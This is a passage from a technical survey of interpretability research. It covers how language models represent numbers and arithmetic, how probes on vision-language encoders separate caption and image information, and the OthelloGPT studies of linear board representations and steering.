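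The circular form tolerates noise better than the linear one. On the line, 47 and 48 are only a hundredth of the range apart, while on a circle with period 10 they are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. They then added numbers by summing their positions on this line and taking the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

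### Which forms affect the answer

Zhu and colleagues tested the value line in two ways, both on Mistral 7B with four-digit sums. First they patched in hidden states from a run in which the first number was 9999. The probes could read the first number's value at every later token, but patching the tokens outside the numbers hardly changed the answer, except at the last token, so the model did not use most of these copies of the value.

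The researchers also patched the digits themselves. For 5678 + 1234, the model normally answers 6912. When they replaced the hidden state at the digit 6 with the one from a run with 9999, the answer became 7212, as if the first number were 5978. A probe can read the value of all the digits so far, which was 99 at this position in the 9999 run. If the model had used that value, the first number would have become 9978. So at this stage the model used the single digit rather than the running value.

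In the second test, they steered the model by adding the direction of a probe for the answer at layers 14 to 19. This produced a larger answer in 73% of cases, far more often than a control that only lengthened the hidden state. The value direction at the end of the problem therefore influences the output. But any larger number counted as a success, and in one example the answer rose from 6455 to 12515, so the result is not evidence of precise control.

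Levy and Geva tested whether they could make Llama 3 8B output a specific number. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn at layer 3, which should change that digit by 5. Rotating the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Edits along the value line that aimed for a particular number succeeded in under 1% of cases. The digit circles thus affect the model's output, but most edits missed the exact target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or that some information had moved to later tokens before layer 3.

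Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of GPT-2-XL's blocks. Accuracy without any removal was 99.7%.

| Blocks changed | Accuracy without long waves (%) | Accuracy without short waves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| Feed-forward | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The errors matched the Fourier account's predictions. Without long waves in the feed-forward blocks, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention blocks, it missed by less than 6.

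Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the most direct test of a complete formula. They ran GPT-J on one sum, patched in the hidden state of a number from another sum, and measured how much this raised the logit (the score before softmax) of the other sum's answer. The real hidden state raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. A substitute built from the nine-function helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% of the full effect. The helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, so the line contributed little. The nine directions along which the hidden states vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. When they fitted the helix to numbers in shuffled order, it had no meaningful effect, so the helix does not work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

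The helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation when GPT-J divided by 5, multiplied by 1.5 or solved x − a = 0. These tasks seem to rely on information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

### From two numbers to their sum

None of these tests shows how a model combines two numbers. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) had already studied this in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They patched the output of every attention and feed-forward block in GPT-J, using pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. They found that early feed-forward blocks process the numbers where they appear, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and feed-forward blocks around layers 19 and 20 add the result to that token's representation.

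To check that these late blocks carry the result rather than the original numbers, they used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In these pairs, the second half of the layers at the last token accounted for 4.4% of the feed-forward blocks' total effect, down from 40.2%. This share should not have fallen if the blocks carried the original numbers. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained on arithmetic showed similar drops. When GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the question, the share was 8.7%, so these blocks do more than write numbers.

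Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found the same stage in Llama 3 8B using a linear probe with 1,000 classes, one for each possible answer. The probe could read the answer accurately only at the last token, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. The researchers then examined individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward block, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

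Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of a single number, such as whether it is even. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them each raise the score of 158 slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

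Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where their rule applied, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, which is probably why accuracy did not fall further. When neurons were instead chosen to fit each problem, switching off 25 per layer in Pythia-6.9B brought accuracy close to zero, even early in its training.

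Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a single method instead, which they call the Clock algorithm after earlier work on small transformers. It adds numbers by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, 47 is at 252° and 15 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of 2, the last digit of 62. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Patching in a helix built only from the sum had a strong effect at the last token, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which they think may use other methods too.

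The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers can use the circle with period 2, and one that responds to a range can use the line or the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted periodic functions and kept roughly 75% of the performance. The disagreement is about whether such neurons together carry out one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues consider the Fourier features only part of the mechanism, but they defined the rule types themselves by looking for patterns that people can recognise. The evidence for the helix as an input to addition is strong in GPT-J, but the evidence for the Clock algorithm will be incomplete until someone finds its central step.

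### Probes that detect errors

A model can give a wrong answer while its hidden states carry information about the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with 800 three-digit sums, about half of which it got wrong. From the hidden state at the equals sign, they tried to predict the first digit of the sum with four kinds of probe:

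- a regressor, which rounds w·h + b to the nearest digit;
- a circular probe, which computes the angle θ of the point given by two weighted sums, w₁·h and w₂·h, and predicts 10θ/2π;
- a linear classifier with one class per digit;
- a network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

The regressor did poorly at every layer, while the other three probes predicted the model's own answer with about 92% accuracy in the last layers. Sun and colleagues call only the regressor a "linear probe", but the classifier is also linear. It can tell the digits apart even though they do not lie in order along one line, as with the days of the week.

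The same three kinds of probe also predicted the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. A probe that only copied the model's answer would have scored about 50%. The probes also seem unlikely to have added the two original numbers themselves, because separate probes could read the digits of those numbers at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, while the correct sum became readable only much later. Sun and colleagues conclude that the late hidden states probably contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe cleans up. They did not intervene on this information, so their result shows only that it can be decoded.

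Probes can detect a model's arithmetic errors. One detector uses two circular probes, one trained to predict the model's answer and the other the correct answer, and reports an error when they disagree. Most of the detectors tested were more than 90% accurate. Probes trained on plain sums were also over 80% accurate on the addition steps that the model wrote while solving school word problems. When the researchers had the model redo the steps that a probe flagged, it corrected at most 11% of the wrong ones and spoiled none of the correct ones.

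### Magnitude in newer studies

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares the distances between the hidden states of different numbers. The logarithm of a number's size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in these distances, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This supports Zhu and colleagues' choice of a logarithmic target. It doesn't refute Levy and Geva, because the paper tested how many digits a number has, not which digits.

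Probes can also predict a number before the model writes it. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), a language model continues a series of measurements. A probe predicts the order of magnitude of the model's next value with over 90% accuracy before the model writes the first digit. The probe can also estimate the mean and median of the values the model might produce, which would otherwise require sampling many answers.

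In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A linear probe on Mistral 7B recovered the size of such numbers with a median error of 2.3%, but the error was 19% on numbers in scientific papers. On the comparison questions, a probe trained on both ordinary and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998. A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had 0.34 on ordinary notation.

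Linear probes on the models' activations at the end of the question identified the larger of two numbers with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B nearly always chose the second number. This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on examples of the task, while the models had a single example in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the task, the models averaged 91.6%, closing most of the gap. The original models had the information but had not learned to use it to answer this kind of question.

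Yuchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models and a probe together, so that the hidden states encoded more accurately which number is larger. Average accuracy rose further, to 94.8%, although it fell slightly in Llama 3.1 8B. They present this as evidence that better internal information leads to better answers. But the extra training could have changed much else in the models, and they did not test whether editing the encoded comparison in a running model would change its answer.

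## Colour, size and position in image-and-text encoders, 2020 to 2022

When a model receives an image and a caption, the information a probe reads may come from either one. A probe might predict that a banana is yellow because the image shows a yellow banana, or because the caption contains the word "banana". Between 2020 and 2022, researchers probed such models for the colour, size and position of objects and developed controls to find out which input the answer came from.

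### How the encoders join an image and a caption

UNITER, LXMERT and ViLT are encoders that turn an image and its caption into hidden states. Unlike the newer models that Tao and colleagues (2024) probed, they do not generate answers word by word. Each token can draw on tokens both before and after it, as in BERT.

UNITER and LXMERT first run an object detector, Faster R-CNN, which typically picks out 36 regions of the image and produces a vector for each. These vectors serve as tokens. UNITER processes the words and regions as one sequence in a single 12-layer transformer, so information from any region can reach any word from the first layer on. LXMERT processes words and regions separately until its last five layers, where they exchange information. ViLT uses a single transformer, like UNITER, but it has no object detector and instead cuts the image into small squares and makes a token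 from each.

During pre-training, these models learn to predict hidden words and whether a caption matches an image. A summary token at the start of the text collects information from both the text and the image. To adapt a model to a new task, researchers usually fine-tune it by training a classifier on this token's last hidden state and adjusting the rest of the model at the same time.

### The first multimodal probes

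Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, studied simpler models that produce one vector for the whole image and another for the whole caption. Their probes predicted the kinds of object in an image, the number of objects, and whether a word in the caption had been swapped. The table gives linear-probe scores for one of these models, VSE++, and for BERT, which received only the caption.

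| Input to the probe | Kinds of object | Number of objects | Swapped word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.605 | 0.502 |
| VSE++, image vector | 0.768 | 0.613 | 0.506 |
| VSE++, caption vector | 0.863 | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| VSE++, both vectors | 0.901 | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| BERT, caption only | 0.365 | 0.599 | 0.768 |

The image and the caption complemented each other when the probe predicted kinds of object. The number of objects was hard to predict from any of the vectors. BERT's score for kinds of object was low, but a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.878 on the same vectors, so the low score doesn't mean that the captions lacked the information.

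The swapped-word task was meant to test whether a model connects the caption with the image, but BERT did best on it without access to the images. One altered caption described "a young mime", instead of a young man, beside a herd of cattle. Such captions often sound odd, which a good language model can detect from the text alone. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues concluded that the task needed more convincing replacements.

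In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) sorted the hidden states at each layer of UNITER and LXMERT into two groups by similarity and measured how closely these groups matched the division between words and image regions. A score of 1 means the groups match the division exactly, and lower scores mean words and regions are more mixed. On one set of captioned photographs, UNITER's score fell from 0.36 at the first layer to 0.20 at the last. LXMERT's rose from 0.42 to 0.75 over the first four of its shared layers and then dropped to 0.43. The researchers suggest that LXMERT keeps words and regions apart because it has separate weights for each.

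Cao and colleagues also found that UNITER's summary token gave more attention to words than to image regions, especially in the middle layers. They report in their supplement that the token in an untrained model gave 0.66 of its attention to the image and 0.28 to the text, probably because there are usually more regions than words. The preference for text therefore seems to come from training.

Cao and colleagues infer that the model's decisions depend more on text than on images. Attention weights alone cannot establish this, because a token with a large weight may still contribute little to the output. Changing the input is a more direct test. The survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of models that follow written directions through a visual environment. Hiding words from these models sharply lowered their performance, but hiding the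 entire image did not.

### The study by Salin and colleagues

In *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022) tried to separate what a probe can read from the caption, from the image and from the two together. They probed UNITER, LXMERT and ViLT after pre-training and after fine-tuning. Some tasks concerned only language, some only the image, and the multimodal tasks were meant to require both.

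Farah's internship slides, *Sondage des représentations Vision-Langage*, report that the researchers trained linear probes on each model's hidden states. BERT served as the reference for text, and ResNet and ViT, a vision transformer, for images. These references help to interpret the multimodal scores. If a probe on UNITER predicts an object's size no better than a probe on BERT, there is no sign that UNITER has added anything useful from the image.

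The researchers also built new datasets that gave models less opportunity to rely on bias. A dataset is biased if the image or the text alone tends to reveal the answer. If nearly every banana in a dataset is yellow, for example, a probe for colour needs only the word "banana". *Towards a better Understanding of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salin, 2023) later recommended designing such tests with balanced datasets and pairs of correct and incorrect examples that differ as little as possible.

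### How a mismatched pair works

The slides list one more control, which is to pair a caption with an image that doesn't belong to it. Suppose that a probe must predict which of the two objects named in a caption takes up more of the image, the first or the second, and that each answer is correct half the time. For "a dog next to a car", the answer is usually the car, so the probe may succeed without any information from the image. A researcher can test this in four steps:

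1. Train the probe on matched pairs and test it on new ones. Suppose that it is right 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
2. Give each test caption an image from another pair, chosen at random, and keep the caption's original label.
3. Run the frozen model on these mismatched pairs and apply the probe to the new hidden states. The image now says nothing about the label, so only the caption can lift accuracy above 50%.
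4. Compare the two results. If accuracy is still 78%, the caption supplied almost everything. If it falls to 65%, the caption accounts for about half of the probe's 30-point advantage over guessing.

If accuracy falls to 50%, the probe depended on the right image, but it may not have depended on the caption. The researcher can test this by keeping the image and its label and exchanging the caption. If a property requires both inputs, accuracy should fall to 50% after either exchange.

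These encoders learn to detect mismatches between image and caption during pre-training, so a wrong image may also lower accuracy by making the hidden states unlike those of the matched pairs the probe was trained on. Training a second probe on mismatched pairs avoids this problem, and its accuracy on new mismatched pairs shows how well a probe can predict the label from the caption alone.

Mismatched pairs measure how much one input contributes by itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's random tags measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They have an advantage over a reference model such as BERT because the encoder stays the same, whereas BERT differs from UNITER in its training as well as in its lack of images. They are also useful for tasks that concern only the language or only the image, because they prevent the other input from revealing the answer.

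Other researchers have used similar controls. Sim and colleagues describe a measure of how far a trained classifier's accuracy falls when the images or the texts are shuffled across test examples. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, remove all or part of one input and test how well the model predicts the other.

### What the probes found

Salin and colleagues found that the models connected colour across text and image, but seemed to rely on bias in the text for size and position. UNITER did best overall on the language tasks and ViLT on the vision tasks.

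The difference may arise because colour usually belongs to a single region, so the model only has to match a word with that region. It may have to compare several regions to judge whether an object is large or on the left. Missing input is a less likely explanation, at least for LXMERT, which receives the coordinates of each region along with its vector. But *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models* (2022) points out that pre-training has no objective for position.

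That study changed the position word in a caption to its opposite, such as "left" to "right". LXMERT scored about 96% on the original task but could not solve the version that depended on position. This agrees with the result of Salin and colleagues.

The evidence on size is more mixed. *Probing Cross-Modal Representations in Multi-Step Relational Reasoning* (2021) used probes to study how models compare the sizes of objects in abstract scenes, including comparisons across three images. It concluded that pre-trained models can perform this kind of reasoning and learn representations for unfamiliar tasks. Abstract shapes, unlike dogs and cars, have no typical size, so the models may have been less able to guess relative sizes from the text.

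A model that connects colour words with images can still default to an object's usual colour. Malik and Johansson (2022) compared models' predictions for images that fit a stereotype, such as an object in its usual colour, with predictions for images that break it. The older models LXMERT and VisualBERT seemed less sensitive to the image and more affected by stereotypes than the newer FLAVA.

Salin and colleagues also found that the models could detect adversarial captions, which differ slightly in meaning from correct ones. This is compatible with the weak results for size and position, since a model can detect that a word doesn't fit an image without encoding where the objects are.

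Fine-tuning on tasks that combine images and text did not necessarily improve the models' multimodal ability, possibly in part because the tasks do not always require the images. Sim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered questions about images competitively without access to the images. If a model can guess "yellow" from a question about a banana, training on that question does little to teach it to use the image.

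Farah suggests that the object detector may also limit multimodal performance. ViLT's strong results on the vision tasks are consistent with this, although ViLT differs from the other two models in other ways besides having no detector. According to the survey by Sim and colleagues, Frank and colleagues found that the detector's labels matched the correct ones only 38% of the time, so models that learn from these labels receive unreliable information about what the image shows.

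Salin and colleagues tested image-text understanding and included no mathematical or logical task. Their probes also can't establish that the models themselves rely on textual bias, because the researchers did not erase or change the information in the hidden states.

### The models' own choices

In a second study, *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?*, Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues (2022) measured the models' own choices instead of training probes. They gave each model an image and two sentences, such as "A man is wearing a hat" and "A man is wearing glasses", and checked which sentence it scored as the better match. The image also showed someone else wearing glasses, so recognising a man and a pair of glasses was not enough to choose correctly.

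Each example had a counterpart with a different image, for which the other sentence was correct. A model earned a point only if it chose correctly for both images. Random choices would succeed 25% of the time, while a model that ignored the images would score zero because it would choose the same sentence both times. The researchers also cropped each image to the person in question, which usually removed the misleading details. In a third test, they used versions of the models all trained on the same automatically collected captions.

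| Model | Full image (%) | Cropped image (%) | Full image, same training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 57 | 69 | 20 |
| UNITER | 54 | 64 | 24 |
| ViLT | 40 | 75 | – |
| ViLBERT | 28 | 66 | 27 |

LXMERT, UNITER and ViLT therefore did use the image, but they scored far below the 100% that a human annotator reached on a sample. They were better at matching single words with an image than at identifying which person a description applied to.

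The original versions of LXMERT and UNITER had also learned from captions that people wrote to describe images in detail. Both models lost their advantage when all the models were trained on the same data, so Nikolaus and colleagues emphasise the quality of training data. Salin (2023), reviewing such data in *État des lieux des transformers Vision-Langage*, similarly argues that models seem to need examples of spatial reasoning to understand position, such as the questions about images used to train LXMERT. These examples may be necessary, but they weren't enough for LXMERT, which still failed when the correct answer depended on a single position word.

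## The Othello board inside a game-playing model, 2022 and 2023

A board game is a convenient way to test whether a model tracks where things are. A short program can work out the exact position after any list of moves, and the rules determine which moves should become legal if a researcher changes a disc in the model's internal representation of the board. Photographs are harder to use because people have to label them and the captions give away part of the answer. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 used a transformer that had learned Othello from lists of moves. In the first, only a probe with a hidden layer could read the board well, but the second changed the labels and found that a linear probe could then read it almost perfectly.

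### The game and the model

Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre tiles, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place each new disc so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of the opponent's discs. The player then turns over every disc enclosed in this way. A player with no such move forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

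In the federation's sample game, Black opens at C4. This encloses the white disc on D4 and turns it black. White replies at C3, which encloses D4 along a diagonal and turns it white again. The move list, "C4, C3", doesn't mention D4, although that disc has changed colour twice. A reader has to apply the rules to the whole list to work out the disc's colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its hidden states have 512 entries. Each of the 60 tiles on which a player can place a disc is one token. The training data included no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which tiles, such as C3 and C4, are neighbours. The model learned to play legally rather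 than well, since the training games had no strategy.

On new games, OthelloGPT's top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the model had not memorised whole games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. These figures count only the model's top-rated move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that OthelloGPT gives to all illegal moves and found that it rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

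### Probes for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. They tried a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer, which computes

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They did this at every layer of three networks. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer of each.

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Two-layer probe (%) |
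|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Trained on championship games | 76.4 | 90.6 |
| Trained on random legal games | 79.6 | 98.3 |

Always guessing "empty" would be right 52.95% of the time. The linear probe did much better, but it had most of that advantage even on the untrained network. Training the network raised the linear probe's accuracy by only about six points and the two-layer probe's by almost 24. Li and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board nonlinearly.

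A two-layer probe might have recovered the list of moves from the hidden state and worked out the board by itself. Testing the probe on an untrained network is a check on this, as it was for Zhang and Bowman. The probe did poorly there, so it is unlikely to have worked out the whole board by itself on the trained network. It could still have done the last step, with its hidden layer combining simpler features from the trained model into colours, and the comparison with an untrained network would not detect this.

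### Editing the decoded board

To find out whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed it. They took a partial game, chose one tile, and adjusted the hidden state until the two-layer probe reported a different disc there:

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h.

L is the probe's cross-entropy loss with the edited board as the target, and α is the step size. The probe's weights stay fixed.

Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the researchers changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back, presumably because attention brought in information from earlier moves, whose hidden states still matched the real board. They therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last, always on the hidden state for the latest move.

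They scored the result by comparing the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the N moves the model rated highest and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. For example, if the legal moves were A, B and C and the model's top three were A, B and D, that made two errors, because D is illegal and C is missing.

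When scored against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Errors always come in pairs under this scoring, so at least 94% of the 1,000 test cases had none. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorized the right moves for these boards, because they could not have appeared in its training games.

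The predictions were right for a board that the researchers had chosen, whereas simply damaging the hidden state would have made them bad. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a loss of accuracy after erasure, which the damage itself may cause.

Li and colleagues also edited each tile in turn and measured how far the probability of a particular move fell. In the model trained on random games, the tiles with the largest effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other tiles also mattered, which fits its training, since strong players consider more than legality.

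### From black and white to mine and yours

The successful edits made it more convincing that the model represented the board nonlinearly, and made the linear representation hypothesis less convincing. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the two-layer probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello studies, had thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

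Nanda found the first clue in individual neurons. Some were active only on odd moves in one game and only on even moves in another. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 white. This rule is simpler when described by whose discs they are instead of by colour, because in both cases the same disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and the other belongs to the opponent. Nanda then trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Both were close to perfect, and each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once its two colours were swapped.

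In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this systematically on the model trained on random games. They relabelled every tile as "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (a disc of the opponent) or "empty". The probe was still an ordinary linear probe with three classes per tile. They trained a new one for each layer and tested it on 1,000 new games. They had up to 3.5 million games available for training, but about 100,000 samples were enough in practice.

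The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the paper's notation, x⁰ is the starting vector, and higher superscripts mark the hidden states after successive layers.

| Hidden state | Linear probe, random network | Linear probe, colours | Two-layer probe, colours | Linear probe, mine or yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
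| x³ | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Nanda and colleagues also give a probabilistic baseline that uses no hidden states. For each tile, it predicts the state that was most common at that point in the game across 60,000 training games, and it was right 61.8% of the time.

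The linear probe levelled off at 75% with the black and white labels but reached 99.6% with the relative ones. Changing the labels therefore improved accuracy slightly more than adding a hidden layer had, and it kept the probe simple. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later measured 99% with the relative labels in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

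The relative probe's 90.9% at x⁰ looks too high for a starting vector, which contains only the latest move and its place in the list. Nanda and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that, using this vector, they could tell empty from occupied tiles only 76.8% of the time, and a probe that must also identify each disc's owner cannot do better. The relative probe's figures are probably listed one layer too early. This would not affect the comparison between relative and colour labels, since the linear colour probe stays near 75% at every later layer.

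The random-network baseline is also doubtful, but in the other direction. Its accuracy of 34% to 37% is about what guessing among three options would give, and a properly fitted probe should at least match the 53% from always choosing "empty". Li and colleagues obtained 71% to 73% from linear probes on an untrained network. The relative probe beats this harder baseline by more than 26 points.

### Why a linear probe needs the new labels

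Suppose that a hidden state contains two numbers about an occupied tile. The first, m, is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). The second, s, is +1 on odd turns and −1 on even turns. If neither player has forfeited a turn, Black moves on odd turns and White on even turns, so the disc is black when the product ms is +1 and white when it is −1.

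| Disc | Turn | m × s | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, m = +1 | Odd, s = +1 | +1 | Black |
| Yours, m = −1 | Odd, s = +1 | −1 | White |
| Mine, m = +1 | Even, s = −1 | −1 | White |
| Yours, m = −1 | Even, s = −1 | +1 | Black |

The disc on D4 in the sample game illustrates two of these rows. After Black's opening move, it is black and White is to move, so it is "yours" on an even turn. White's reply flips it to white and Black is then to move, so it is still "yours" on an odd turn. A disc that is not flipped keeps its colour but alternates between "mine" and "yours".

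A linear probe for "mine" needs only m. A linear probe for "black" would need weights a and b and a constant c such that am + bs + c is positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones. The two black cases give

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0.

Adding them leaves 2c > 0, so c must be positive. The two white cases give

−a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0,

and adding these leaves 2c < 0. No constant can be both positive and negative, so no such probe exists. In a drawing, the four cases are the corners of a square with the black cases at opposite corners, and no straight line has both of them on one side and both white corners on the other. It is the same obstacle as in the earlier example of the two numbers and their odd or even sum.

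A single hidden layer is enough to remove it. The expression

ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s)

equals 2 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones. Nanda suggests that the two-layer probe of Li and colleagues did something like this, reading the owner of each disc and the player to move, then combining them. On that account OthelloGPT supplied a linear board and the probe added the last step, which the researchers then attributed to the model's representation.

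The toy case explains how a linear colour probe can fail even though the hidden state determines every colour, but it does not explain the measured 75%. A straight line can also classify three of the four corners correctly, which is 75%. The match is a coincidence, because the real task has a third class and a linear probe trained by cross-entropy on equal numbers of the four corners would give each colour a probability of 0.5.

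The 75% is better judged against the number of empty tiles. Given the share of empty tiles in Li and colleagues' data, a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the other colours at random would be right about 76% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how accurately the board can be predicted from simple information about the moves. A classifier given who had placed each disc and how long ago, but which did not work out any flips, reached 80%, while a linear colour probe on OthelloGPT reached 74%. The colour probe's score is therefore no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. The relative probe reached 99%, compared with 81% from the same simple information, so its score is evidence that the model does.

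The relative labels also suit the task. If every disc on the board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's. A model that records colours therefore needs separate rules for Black and White, or some way of converting between them. A model that records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move can use the same rules on every turn. Researchers had chosen black and white because people describe the board that way. Nanda and colleagues warn against such preconceptions, using the example of a neuron that stores the square of a distance. The neuron looks nonlinear to someone probing for distance, but linear to someone probing for its square. When a linear probe fails, another linear probe may still succeed if it uses a different description of the same property.

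### Steering with a single vector

Each row of the relative probe's weights is a direction, so Nanda and colleagues could edit the board without gradient descent. To turn a disc from yours to mine, they added that tile's "mine" direction, w, at each layer, using the usual steering formula h′ = h + αw. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction instead. Removing discs was a new test, since Li and colleagues had only changed their colours. Nanda and colleagues used the same scoring as before, with 1,000 cases.

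| Average errors | No edit | Gradient edit with the two-layer probe | Adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The linear edit worked at least as well as the more complicated one. By the same reasoning as above, at least 95% of the flips and 99% of the erasures produced exactly the right set of moves. Gradient descent, used in the earlier experiment, can push a hidden state in almost any direction that satisfies the probe, including directions the model would never use by itself. The linear result rules out this worry, because a fixed vector with an adjustable strength allows much less freedom. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a parallel study, also found that linear edits to the board changed OthelloGPT's predictions at certain layers around the middle of the network.

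This control is unusually precise compared with the edits to digits in Llama 3 8B, which produced exactly the intended number in at most 15% of cases. That may be partly because the problem is small. OthelloGPT only predicts moves, and the board is enough to determine which are legal, so training strongly favored a representation of the board that is accurate and easy to read.

The edits have limits that the error counts don't show. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the model may repair itself, as other researchers have observed in language models. The counts also consider only which moves score highest. In Nanda's first trials, which edited a single layer, newly legal moves tended to score somewhat lower than moves that had been legal all along,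 and the strength of the edit had to be adjusted for each case.

### How the model finds empty tiles

A linear direction can also help identify which parts of the model compute a feature. The residual stream is a sum, so a linear probe's score splits exactly into contributions from the starting vector and from each attention head and feed-forward block. Nanda and colleagues used this to explain how OthelloGPT recognises empty tiles.

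Apart from the four in the centre, a tile is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared in the list of moves, because nobody ever removes a disc. The model therefore doesn't need the rules of the game for this part of the board. It needs only to collect the earlier moves, which is what attention does. A head in the first layer multiplies the vector of an earlier token by two matrices, V and O, and adds the result to the hidden state at the current move:

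played(A4) = embedding(A4) · V · O.

If this vector means "A4 has been played", it should point away from the probe's "empty" direction for A4. Nanda and colleagues compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over the 60 tiles was −0.862. They calculated this from the weights alone, without running the model.

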